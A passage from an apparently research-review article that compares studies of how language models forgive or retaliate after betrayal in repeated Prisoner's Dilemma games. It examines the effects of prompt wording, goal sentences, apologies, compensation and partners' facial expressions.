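GPT-4 may have become more forgiving because of an accidental effect of wording, rather than because the prompt said that the other player makes mistakes. Its response to the one-time defector had already changed in two of the nine combinations of option letters and currency, with no mention of mistakes. Akata and colleagues do not report testing a control sentence, such as an irrelevant one of similar length or one saying that the other player never makes mistakes. The prompt that announced the opponent's moves is a partial control, since it also added information about the other player. It made GPT-4 less cooperative, so extra text about the opponent does not always lead to forgiveness.

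The researchers also don't report how many runs they did for this condition. Repeating an identical prompt would add little, because they had set GPT-4 to give its most probable answer. Varying the letters, the currencies and the wording of the sentence would be more informative. A fuller test could follow *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026), which uses a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with 30 independent simulations per condition and varies how the prompt frames the instructions, describes the model's persona and presents the history.

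When Akata and colleagues later had 195 people play against GPT-4, they did not use the mistake framing but a different change to the prompt, which they considered more reliable. They therefore never tested the mistake framing with a partner who could respond to GPT-4's forgiveness or take advantage of it.

### Could a partner exploit the excuse?

GPT-4's single retaliation gave it some protection against a player that defects once and pretends it was a mistake. If GPT-4 did cooperate from round three onwards, the one-time defector finished with 74 points, 6 fewer than it would have earned by cooperating throughout. If GPT-4 had not retaliated, the defector would have earned 82, 2 more than by cooperating throughout.

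More lenient strategies are easier to exploit. An opponent facing tit-for-two-tats can defect in every other round without triggering punishment. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, the opponent would average 9 points a round and the lenient player 4.

A player who hides a few deliberate defections among real errors is also hard to catch. If errors flip 10 per cent of moves, a player who always means to cooperate will defect in 10 per cent of rounds on average, and one who means to defect in 10 per cent of rounds will defect in 18 per cent. Over ten rounds, that is an average of 1.8 defections instead of 1, which is too small a difference to identify the cheat.

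Some of Fudenberg and colleagues' participants said they had tried something similar, cooperating at first and then defecting in the hope that their partner would blame the defections on error. Few people seem to have played this way, and the rewards for exploiting leniency were small. When the benefit from cooperation was highest and the error rate was 1/8, the best exploitative strategy the researchers considered would have earned only 0.2 per cent more than the best cooperative one.

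It also matters who offers the excuse. GPT-4 read about mistakes in the experimenter's instructions, which it had little reason to doubt, whereas a partner who makes the same claim may be lying. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) let people in a noisy repeated game tell each other which move they had intended. Most messages were honest, but most participants lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the benefits of cooperating were large and reduced it when they were smaller. Arechar and colleagues conclude that such talk helps only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

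An agent negotiating for someone would usually be in this second position, with only the other side's word that a broken agreement was a mistake. A system prompt telling the agent to expect mistakes could make it more forgiving of both honest and dishonest partners.

### No repeat on newer models

No one appears to have published a replication of the mistake framing on models released in 2025 or 2026. The nearest studies each lack an essential part of it. In the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues used, Gemini cooperated again after one betrayal, but without a sentence about mistakes, so the result doesn't show what adding one would do. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of apologies between language model agents, any message of regret comes from the other player.

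*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) includes real errors in some of its matches. But its language models, like those in Zúñiga Bolívar's study, only write strategies in advance, so they can plan for errors, whereas GPT-4 had to respond to a betrayal during play.

A new test should begin with models that rarely or never forgive on their own, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Running the same prompts with the sentence about mistakes, with a control sentence, and with several stated error rates would show whether the sentence still restores cooperation and whether the models take the chance of an accident into account.

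## Which other phrasings change the response?

Adding one sentence that gives a model a goal or an attitude, such as fairness, can change it from never forgiving to punishing for a single round or not at all. Researchers have also reworded the game, drawn attention to its total score and asked the model to predict the other player's move. Those changes often affect how much a model cooperates, but the published results rarely show whether they make it punish for fewer rounds.

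### Giving the model a goal

Pal and colleagues repeated their one-round experiment nine times, adding a different sentence to the prompt each time. Four sentences were competitive, four were cooperative, and the researchers classed "Play like a pro" as neutral. The table shows how many rounds, on average, each model would punish a one-time defector in a long game, calculated from its answers as (1 − pCD)/pDC. "Defects first" marks a model that usually or always opens with defection, so its later defections are not retaliation.

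| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 | No end | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Try to get more points than the other agent | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first | No end |
| Exploit the other agent as much as possible | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first |
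| Maximize your own number of points | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first | 3.1 | No end |
| Think about winning | Defects first | Defects first | Defects first | 7.1 | No end |
| Play like a pro | 10 | 5.6 | No end | 2.8 | No end |
| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
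| Think about fair outcomes | 1 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Be a saint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The competitive sentences reduced cooperation throughout in Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, which then defected in the first round and usually even after mutual cooperation. When instructed to exploit the other agent, all five models always defected, except that GPT-5 and Llama cooperated in a few first rounds.

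The other three competitive sentences changed only how Llama responded to defection. It still cooperated in the first round and after mutual cooperation in every trial, but almost never after either player defected. This moved it from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger. "Play like a pro" had the same effect on Llama, and it also lengthened Claude's punishment from one round to ten, because Claude returned to cooperation after DC in only 5 of 50 trials instead of all 50.

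Adding "Maximize your own number of points" to the prompt turned Claude from Forgiver into a constant defector, even though the models had already been told that the final reward was the total number of points. Two constant defectors earn 1 point a round each instead of 3. In every condition, Pal and colleagues also gave the models a general instruction to follow specified goals, which may have made them unusually responsive to a sentence that names a goal. Adding a goal had not made the older GPT-4 any more forgiving.

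The cooperative sentences almost entirely affected how the models responded to defection, since the models already cooperated almost every time when nobody had defected. "Think about fair outcomes" led four models to play something close to Forgiver, including GPT-4o, which otherwise never forgives. Gemini went further and overlooked the betrayal in 48 of 50 trials.

All of these results come from prompts that showed only the previous round. GPT-5 punished for much longer when the prompt showed two rounds, and Pal and colleagues did not test the added sentences with that longer history.

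### Sentences that remove the punishment

A model that stops punishing is easy to exploit. Against an opponent that always defects, a memory-one player cooperates in the long run in a share of rounds equal to

x = pDD / (1 − pCD + pDD).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the defector averages 1 + 4x points a round. This is more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation whenever pCD + pDD > 1. The next table shows the defector's average against each model.

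| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit | 5.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Think about fair outcomes | 3.0 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Be a saint | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

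"Be a saint" eliminated punishment in every model except Llama. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" did the same in Claude and GPT-4o, although it doesn't ask the model to tolerate being exploited.

Even the four milder sentences made every model cooperate after every mutual defection (pDD = 1), so a constant defector earns at least as much as a cooperator would, and more if the model ever cooperates right after a betrayal. Against generous tit-for-tat with a q of one third, the same defector would earn only 2.3 points. For GPT-4o, "Think about fair outcomes" ends permanent retaliation with the smallest gain to a constant defector of the four, but it still triples what that defector earns.

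A longer instruction can combine forgiveness with some punishment. The "Resilient Cooperator" persona in *SODE* tells a model to treat occasional defections as noise or mistakes, retaliate briefly and then rebuild cooperation. The researchers tested it in groups of five copies of a small open model, with every pair playing ten rounds.

Copies with the persona cooperated less when only two of the five had it than when all five did. The fall ranged from 3.5 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 23.5 for Gemma 3 12B, so the persona did not make them cooperate regardless of how others played. Its effect on the other three copies depended on the model. Compared with groups where no copy had the persona, ordinary copies of Qwen cooperated 14 points more, while ordinary copies of Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 12 points less. The Llama copies may have been taking advantage of lenient partners. These overall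 rates don't measure how long any punishment lasted.

### Describing the same game differently

Familiar vocabulary can stop a model from responding to the payoffs. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, Ong (2026) swapped the payoffs of the two moves so that the option called "defect" became the cooperative one. A model that followed the payoffs should then have chosen "defect" much more often. The table shows how often two models chose "defect" in the first round of the swapped game, over 20 runs.

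| Wording | GPT-4o, reasons first | GPT-4o, answers directly | Mistral-Nemo, reasons first | Mistral-Nemo, answers directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Drops the name, keeps "cooperate" and "defect" | 35% | 70% | 15% | 0% |
| Calls the options X and Y | 100% | 70% | 75% | 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models chose "cooperate" every time, even though it now meant betraying the other player. Their written reasoning cited tit-for-tat, which they recalled rather than worked out from the rules. When the prompt dropped the name but kept the game's vocabulary, GPT-4o did worse if it reasoned first, because it recognised the game and filled in some of the usual payoffs.

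The neutral version also replaced years in prison with lost dollars and called the game a competition, so the labels may not explain the whole effect. Because Ong recorded only the first round, the study can't show whether vocabulary affects retaliation. It does support the neutral labels that Akata and Pal and their colleagues chose.

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the payoffs fixed and changed how the prompt presented everything else. Two copies of a model played ten rounds per run, with 30 runs for each version. The canonical wording used "cooperate" and "defect". The moralised wording offered a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting. The risk wording described cooperation as safer and defection as riskier, although in any one round a defector gets at least 1 point and a cooperator may get nothing.

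They also showed past rounds as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics, and wrote the same description of a strategic, payoff-maximising player as prose, a bullet list or a table. The figures below are changes in the cooperation rate in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
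|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical to moralised wording | +19.3 | +0.8* | −9.0* | +2.2 |
| Canonical to risk wording | +4.7* | +3.3 | −7.5* | −6.7 |
| History in a table to history in sentences | −6.2 | +0.2* | +9.0* | +0.5* |
| History in a table to sentences with statistics | −4.3 | +2.5* | +13.8* | +0.5* |
| Player description in prose to bullet list | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Player description in prose to table | −1.2* | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |

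Moral language helped one model substantially and the others little or not at all. The way the prompt displayed past rounds mattered even less, and only GPT-5.2 showed a reliable effect. The layout of the player description changed responses by far the most, although the researchers had intended its three versions to be equivalent.

None of these figures isolates the response to a defection, since lower cooperation may reflect more betrayals or longer punishments. Ye and colleagues also ran the models against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, which could help distinguish these explanations, but their summary averages the size of the change over all four opponents.

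One published comparison suggests that retaliation magnifies the effect of layout. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same team, reports GPT-5.2's earnings against the constant cooperator. GPT-5.2 earned 2 points a round more when the description was in a table than when it was in prose. Defecting against this opponent earns 2 points more than cooperating, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in practically every round with the table and practically none with the prose. Its earnings with the bullet list imply that it defected in about 27 per cent of rounds. Yet when two copies played each other with the bullet list, they defected in 77 per cent of their moves, possibly because a copy, unlike the constant cooperator, can retaliate.

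The table layout complicates that explanation. With it, GPT-5.2 exploited the constant cooperator from the start, but two copies of the model cooperated with each other about 97 per cent of the time. The partner's play can't account for the different openings, because the model hasn't seen any moves when it chooses in round one. The prompts for the two set-ups must have differed in some other way. In their templates for past rounds, the researchers called the scripted player an "opponent" and the copy the "other agent", which may be part of the reason.

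### Drawing attention to the total score

*SODE* also tests a reminder that the best move for a single round may not produce the highest total over the whole game. The researchers added it after noticing that reasoning models often calculated the expected payoff of one round and defected. In each 30-round game, the model played against either a generous or an extortionate script. The generous scripts opened with cooperation and never defected after the model had cooperated. The extortionate scripts opened with defection, always defected after the model had defected, and sometimes defected after it had cooperated.

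The reminder widened the gap between Qwen3-8B's cooperation rates with generous and extortionate scripts from 53 to 80 percentage points, but it barely changed the model's response to a fresh betrayal. Qwen's cooperation rate was 93 points lower after CD than after CC without the reminder and 91 points lower with it, so Qwen cooperated after at most 9 per cent of betrayals in either condition.

Cooperation with the extortionate scripts collapsed quickly in both conditions, and the reminder didn't lead Qwen to restore it either. Only the model could have ended the mutual defection, since these scripts never cooperate after it has defected. A player who always cooperated would average about 1.9 points a round against the harsher script and 2.5 against the milder one, compared with 1 for mutual defection. People often refuse to be extorted, and refusing may be a reasonable policy, but it doesn't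 produce the highest total.

Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to the reminder. It cooperated slightly more with extortionate scripts than with generous ones, by 12 points before the reminder and 10 after it. The headline comparison in *SODE* exaggerates the contrast between the models because it sets each model's result with the reminder against its whole group's average without it.

### Predicting before choosing

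Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's next choice before making its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. This led GPT-4 to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes from round five onwards.

There is less reason to expect that asking the player to predict its partner's move will work in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting earns more in the current round whatever the partner does. Correctly predicting that the partner will cooperate could even encourage the player to exploit it, which may have happened when the prompt announced the one-time defector's moves.

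Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds of each game. Participants knew they might face a person or a program, but all played GPT-4. One group faced the ordinary version and the other the version that predicted first. Participants earned a cent per point.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, prediction slightly increased joint cooperation, but participants' scores did not change detectably. Scores could have risen by too little to detect. If joint cooperation replaced mutual defection in a tenth of all rounds, each player would gain only 0.3 points a round, and the experiment could not rule out a gain of up to 0.5. In the Battle of the Sexes, participants' scores rose clearly. Participants were also more likely to believe that the predicting version was human.

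The article doesn't report what GPT-4 did after a participant defected, or how the predicting version treats the one-time defector, so the extra joint cooperation may not have come from forgiveness.

### Do models have a stable disposition to punish?

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* argues that if a bullet list can cut a model's cooperation by three quarters, a study that used prose has not established how cooperative the model is. The paper recommends that researchers vary the wording and the model before drawing a conclusion, and claim no more than those checks support. Pal and colleagues are less concerned about their own results, describing the shifts as predictable because competitive sentences lead to defection and cooperative ones to cooperation.

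The reply is fairly convincing for goals. Changing the goal changes what the model has been asked to do, so a different response is no sign of instability. People would also play differently if told to win rather than to be fair. All four competitive sentences made all five models harsher. Of the 20 combinations of model and cooperative sentence, 14 shortened the punishment of a one-time defector and two left it unchanged. The four that lengthened it all involved Llama, which overlooked 13 of 50 betrayals with no added sentence and none when told to be a saint.

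By contrast, nobody could have predicted the effect of layout from its meaning. A bullet list cut cooperation by 75 points in GPT-5.2 and by 1 in DeepSeek. This result weakens any claim about a model's general level of cooperation that rests on one prompt. It is weaker evidence about forgiveness, which the audits did not measure.

GPT-4o's refusal to forgive appears more stable than Claude's forgiveness. After DC, GPT-4o never returned to cooperation in Pal and colleagues' 300 trials without a cooperative sentence, despite several changes of wording. It always did in the 200 trials with such a sentence, which gave it a reason to care about the other player. For Claude, "Play like a pro" was enough to remove most of its forgiveness.

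The size of the effect is unpredictable even where its direction is predictable. "Think about fair outcomes" made Gemini overlook 48 of 50 betrayals and GPT-4o only 3. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" made Gemini overlook 2 and GPT-4o all 50. A sentence that a developer chose because it made one model forgiving but firm could leave another with no defence against betrayal.

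## Do apologies and compensation from the betrayer restore cooperation?

Models that have just been exploited often cooperate in the next round if the betrayer apologises, but no experiment has shown that the apology causes this. When the betrayer also paid compensation, mutual cooperation followed every time with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but seldom with Claude Opus 4.8 and almost never with Mistral Large 3. *From Apology to Action*, by Grace Ufeoshi and colleagues, reports these results. An apology differs from the mistake framing because it comes from the other player, who may be planning to defect again.

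### A supplied betrayal

The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had gone, rather than waiting for one to betray the other, and covered all four possible outcomes. Each copy then decided whether to apologise and, if it did, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also chose a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. The researchers showed each copy what the other had decided and written, then asked both for their next move, which ended the trial.

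Scores were penalties, so lower was better. There were three versions of the game.

| Version | Defects against a cooperator | Both cooperate | Both defect | Cooperates against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Mild | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harsh | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

All three versions are Prisoner's Dilemmas, but in the harsh version two players who take turns exploiting each other average 5 points, the same as with steady cooperation. A victim can therefore even the score by defecting once while the betrayer cooperates, without reducing the pair's total. In the other two versions, doing so would give the pair 6 fewer points than mutual cooperation.

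The study has 8,640 records, each covering one pair. In 480, the models had information about only the last round. In another 7,680, they also had the outcome of the round before it and which models had apologised then. In the remaining 480, a model could add compensation to its apology.

### How victims responded

The table shows how often each copy cooperated after one had exploited the other and apologised without being able to pay compensation.

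| Model | Betrayer cooperated | Victim cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising, but many of their victims retaliated anyway. Gemini's victims retaliated more than half the time, even though the betrayer was about to cooperate.

Testing whether an apology helps requires comparing how victims respond with and without one. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every betrayal, which left too few cases without an apology to compare. When Claude didn't apologise, its victims then cooperated 46 per cent of the time, 30 percentage points less than after an apology.

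That gap is suggestive, but the apologies may not have caused it, because Claude chose when to apologise and its choice depended on the history. It apologised for about 70 per cent of betrayals when both players had apologised in the previous round, and for 23 per cent when only the betrayer had. Victims saw the same history, so they may have been responding to the earlier exchange of apologies. The gap was in the same direction when the models had no earlier history, which counts against that explanation, but there were only 30 such trials for Claude. Betrayers also cooperated 73 per cent of the time after apologising and 41 per cent otherwise. Both players were copies of Claude, so whatever led the betrayer to apologise and cooperate may also have led the victim to cooperate.

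Even without an apology, betrayed Claude agents forgave far more readily than the five older models that Pal and colleagues tested. Four of those models, including Claude Sonnet 4, never cooperated immediately after being exploited. The models, payoffs and prompts all differ between the studies, so a high rate of cooperation after an apology doesn't by itself show that the apology caused it.

Cooperation was easier to restore when both players had defected. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time, and both copies of each model then cooperated in nearly every trial. Mistral, however, cooperated 49 per cent of the time when it had apologised and 94 per cent when it had not.

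The reason a model gave for apologising was a poor predictor of later cooperation. When the betrayer said it wanted to repair trust, both copies of Claude cooperated about 74 per cent of the time, but both copies of Mistral did so only 23 per cent.

### Mistral's apologies after being exploited

Mistral also apologised when it was the victim. In all 30 trials where it had been exploited and knew of no earlier round, both copies apologised and then defected.

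Knowing about an earlier round changed this. Both copies of Mistral cooperated in 103 of 480 trials, and in almost all of those the round before the betrayal had been mutual cooperation. There were 120 trials with that history, so Mistral must have recovered from the betrayal in more than 80 per cent of them. It apologised almost every time whatever the history, so the apology can't explain the difference. Because the researchers assigned the history, this is stronger causal evidence than anything the study offers about apologies. In Pal and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.3 70B also forgave a betrayal far more often if it followed mutual cooperation.

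In the compensation trials, Mistral again apologised every time it was exploited, typically expressing regret and a wish to rebuild trust. It then defected in all 30 trials, while the copy that had betrayed it cooperated in 21. The apologies therefore wrongly suggested that Mistral would cooperate, although in its accompanying explanation it did urge both players to choose option A next, which was defection.

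### Paying for a betrayal

An apologising model could transfer penalty points from the other player to itself, up to the size of the other player's penalty. If the betrayer had 0 points and the victim 10, a transfer of 5 left them with 5 each. No victim ever compensated its betrayer, because a successful betrayer has no penalty to take over.

What a victim can infer from a transfer depends on its size. A betrayer gives up its gain if it transfers as much as it saved by defecting, but it must usually transfer more to undo the victim's loss. It could also make the transfer in order to exploit the victim again. Without the transfer, both players might defect. If the transfer persuades the victim to cooperate, the betrayer can defect for a penalty of 0, so it comes out ahead as long as the transfer is smaller than the penalty for mutual defection.

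| Points | Conventional | Mild | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayer's gain over mutual cooperation | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Transfer that undoes the victim's loss | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Transfer at which buying another betrayal stops paying | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The next table covers the 30 trials per model in which one copy had exploited the other. The last three columns count only trials with a transfer.

| Model | Trials with a transfer | Average transfer | Betrayer cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
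|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 18 | 1 | 1 |

In the conventional and mild versions, the betrayer lost more through transfers of these average sizes than it had gained from the betrayal, but the victim was still worse off than under mutual cooperation. The transfers were also too small to rule out a plan to defect again, so the victim still needed some trust. They were also weaker than real compensation because the adjusted penalties did not count towards any later score.

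Gemini provides the best evidence that compensation works. All eight victims that received a transfer cooperated, compared with four of the 22 that received an apology alone. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But Gemini chose when to make a transfer, and the messages it sent with a transfer also differed from those it sent without one. In one trial it transferred 5 points and explained that it was sharing the penalty equally. In another it promised to cooperate but said it could not take on extra points, and the victim defected. An apology may be less convincing when the betrayer refuses to make a transfer than when no transfer is possible.

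GPT-5.5 paid compensation in all but one trial, so there are again too few trials without payment for a comparison. Its victims cooperated more often than in the first experiment, where the rate was 66 per cent, but most of those earlier trials included extra history.

With Claude, by contrast, both copies cooperated less often in trials with a transfer (three of 14) than in trials without one (nine of 16), although with so few trials the difference could be chance. Some of the failures look like misunderstandings. In one trial, Claude transferred 2 points and proposed that both players choose option A to avoid mutual losses. Both did, but option A was defection. The selected exchanges don't show how often such misunderstandings happened.

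Mistral compensated its victim every time it betrayed but gained almost nothing from doing so. In 17 trials, it cooperated after compensating the victim, while the victim defected. Mistral was also the only model to transfer points after mutual defection. It transferred 2 points on average, and both copies then cooperated in eight of 30 trials.

### Testing the apology itself

Each model played only against a copy of itself, so the study can't show whether Mistral is bad at apologising or bad at forgiving. Testing GPT-5.5's apologies on victims played by Mistral, and Mistral's on victims played by GPT-5.5, would separate the two explanations. The study also recorded only one further move, so it can't distinguish a victim that would retaliate once from one that would never cooperate again. It is also unknown whether the victims that cooperated were exploited again in the next round, so the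 trials can't show lasting repair.

Experimenters can measure the effect of an apology by controlling who receives one. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* used assigned messages with four small open models and found that the messages' effect depended on whether the partner had just cooperated or defected. However, it measured how often models switched moves, not forgiveness.

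The closest test of assigned amends, *When Talk Is Not Cheap* (Bottom, Gibson and colleagues, 2002), used human players. Students played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a program they believed was another person. The program cooperated for 5 or 15 rounds and then defected. It sent a message that either admitted defecting for its own gain or claimed that the experimenter had taken the wrong card. After several more defections, it sent an apology and a request to return to cooperation.

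Some participants received only the apology and a conditional promise to cooperate. Others also received either an offer to let them exploit the program for one or two rounds or an open-ended question about what it would take to get them to cooperate again. The researchers then announced the last five rounds, in which a selfish player would have little reason to cooperate, and counted how often participants cooperated.

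Words alone helped somewhat, but substantive amends helped significantly more. After a short history, admitting the betrayal also worked better than denying it, so a betrayer may do better to admit an early defection than to pass it off as a mistake. Because every participant received an apology, the experiment is a better test of what amends add to an apology than of whether apologizing works better than silence.

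Many participants ignored the open question. Bottom and colleagues suspected that asking what it would take for the victim to cooperate wrongly put the burden on the victim, so they recruited 40 more people and asked what the betrayer could do.

No comparable experiment follows language models for many rounds after an apology. Chen followed agents that could pay to check a teammate's work for eleven games, but without apologies. That study offers some evidence on whether a good record protects a betrayer, because the culprit's two failures came either at the start or after three reliable games. In the last three games, Claude Opus 4.6 aimed 55 per cent of its checks at the culprit's work after early failures and 39 per cent after later ones, even though the later ones were more recent. The share rose from 21 to 43 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 82 to 92 per cent for GPT-5.1. Recency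 may explain those increases, but a good record did not protect the culprit with every model.

### A regretful face and a second betrayal

A partner can also show regret through facial expressions. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. They told each model that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. After each round, the model saw a picture of the partner's face. Partners with cooperative expressions looked joyful after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. Partners with competitive expressions did the reverse, and neutral partners showed no emotion.

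The researchers compared older models that answer without extended reasoning (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) with newer ones that reason first (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2). In an analysis that pooled the older models with people, players cooperated in 55 per cent of rounds when the partner's expressions were cooperative and 44 per cent when they were competitive. Expressions had no detectable overall effect in the newer models. The partner's moves mattered much more to these models, which cooperated 91 per cent of the time when the partner followed a generous script and 18 per cent when it followed an extortionate one.

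Before each round, the researchers asked the models how likely the partner was to cooperate, and the newer models gave higher estimates when the partner's facial expression was cooperative. Explaining its choice after a first-round betrayal, Claude described the partner's regretful look as encouraging, but thought that cooperating would teach the partner that it could keep defecting. It planned to retaliate, then return to cooperation if the partner did. Gemini gave much the same reasoning. These explanations may not reveal how the models reached their decisions, but they are consistent with the models' moves, since tit-for-tat was the best match for all three models against extortionate partners whose reputation was good or unknown.

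Retaliation made sense because this regret was a poor guide to whether the betrayer would cooperate next. *The interplay of emotion expressions and strategy in promoting cooperation* (de Melo and Terada, 2020) reports that, after exploiting a player, the extortionate script defects again 46 per cent of the time, whatever its face shows. In that experiment, extortionists' expressions had no detectable effect on how much people cooperated, and people found extortionists' cooperative displays less genuine than those of generous partners. Neither experiment tested a betrayer that looked regretful and then cooperated from then on.

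### Winning over a wary partner

The generous script more closely resembles a reformed partner when it has a bad reputation. It cooperates in the first round and always cooperates after the model cooperates, but it usually punishes defection. The table shows how often players cooperated with it in the last round. The model figures come from 39 games per condition for the older models and ten for the newer ones.

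| Player | Good reputation, cooperative face | Bad reputation, cooperative face | Bad reputation, neutral face | Bad reputation, competitive face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 72% | 67% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 28% | 23% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
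| People | 68% | 58% | 39% | 45% |

GPT-4o was still reluctant to cooperate after 19 rounds with a partner willing to do so. Its own defections may have contributed, because the partner's script cooperates in only about 31 per cent of rounds against a constant defector. GPT-5.2's zeros have a different explanation, because it cooperated with generous partners in earlier rounds but defected against all of them in the last, including those with a good reputation. De Melo and colleagues report that all three newer models looked past a partner's bad reputation when its moves and expressions were cooperative, though GPT-5.2 was the most cautious.

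Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically defected briefly against a generous partner with a bad reputation, then settled into cooperation. Across all 54 combinations of newer model and condition, grim trigger fit best only once, for GPT-5.2 facing a generous partner with an unknown reputation and competitive expressions. This result is weak evidence against permanent retaliation, because a generous partner rarely gives a cooperative model anything to punish.

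In de Melo, Terada and Santos (2021), *Emotion expressions shape human social norms and reputations*, 711 people played under the same conditions and then rated their partner. A partner with a bad reputation ended with a good one only if it both played generously and showed cooperative emotions. For the newer models, generous play had most of the effect, though competitive expressions could still undo it in Gemini 3 Flash's last rounds. However, all these partners had only a bad reputation to overcome, and a model that has itself been betrayed may be harder to win back.
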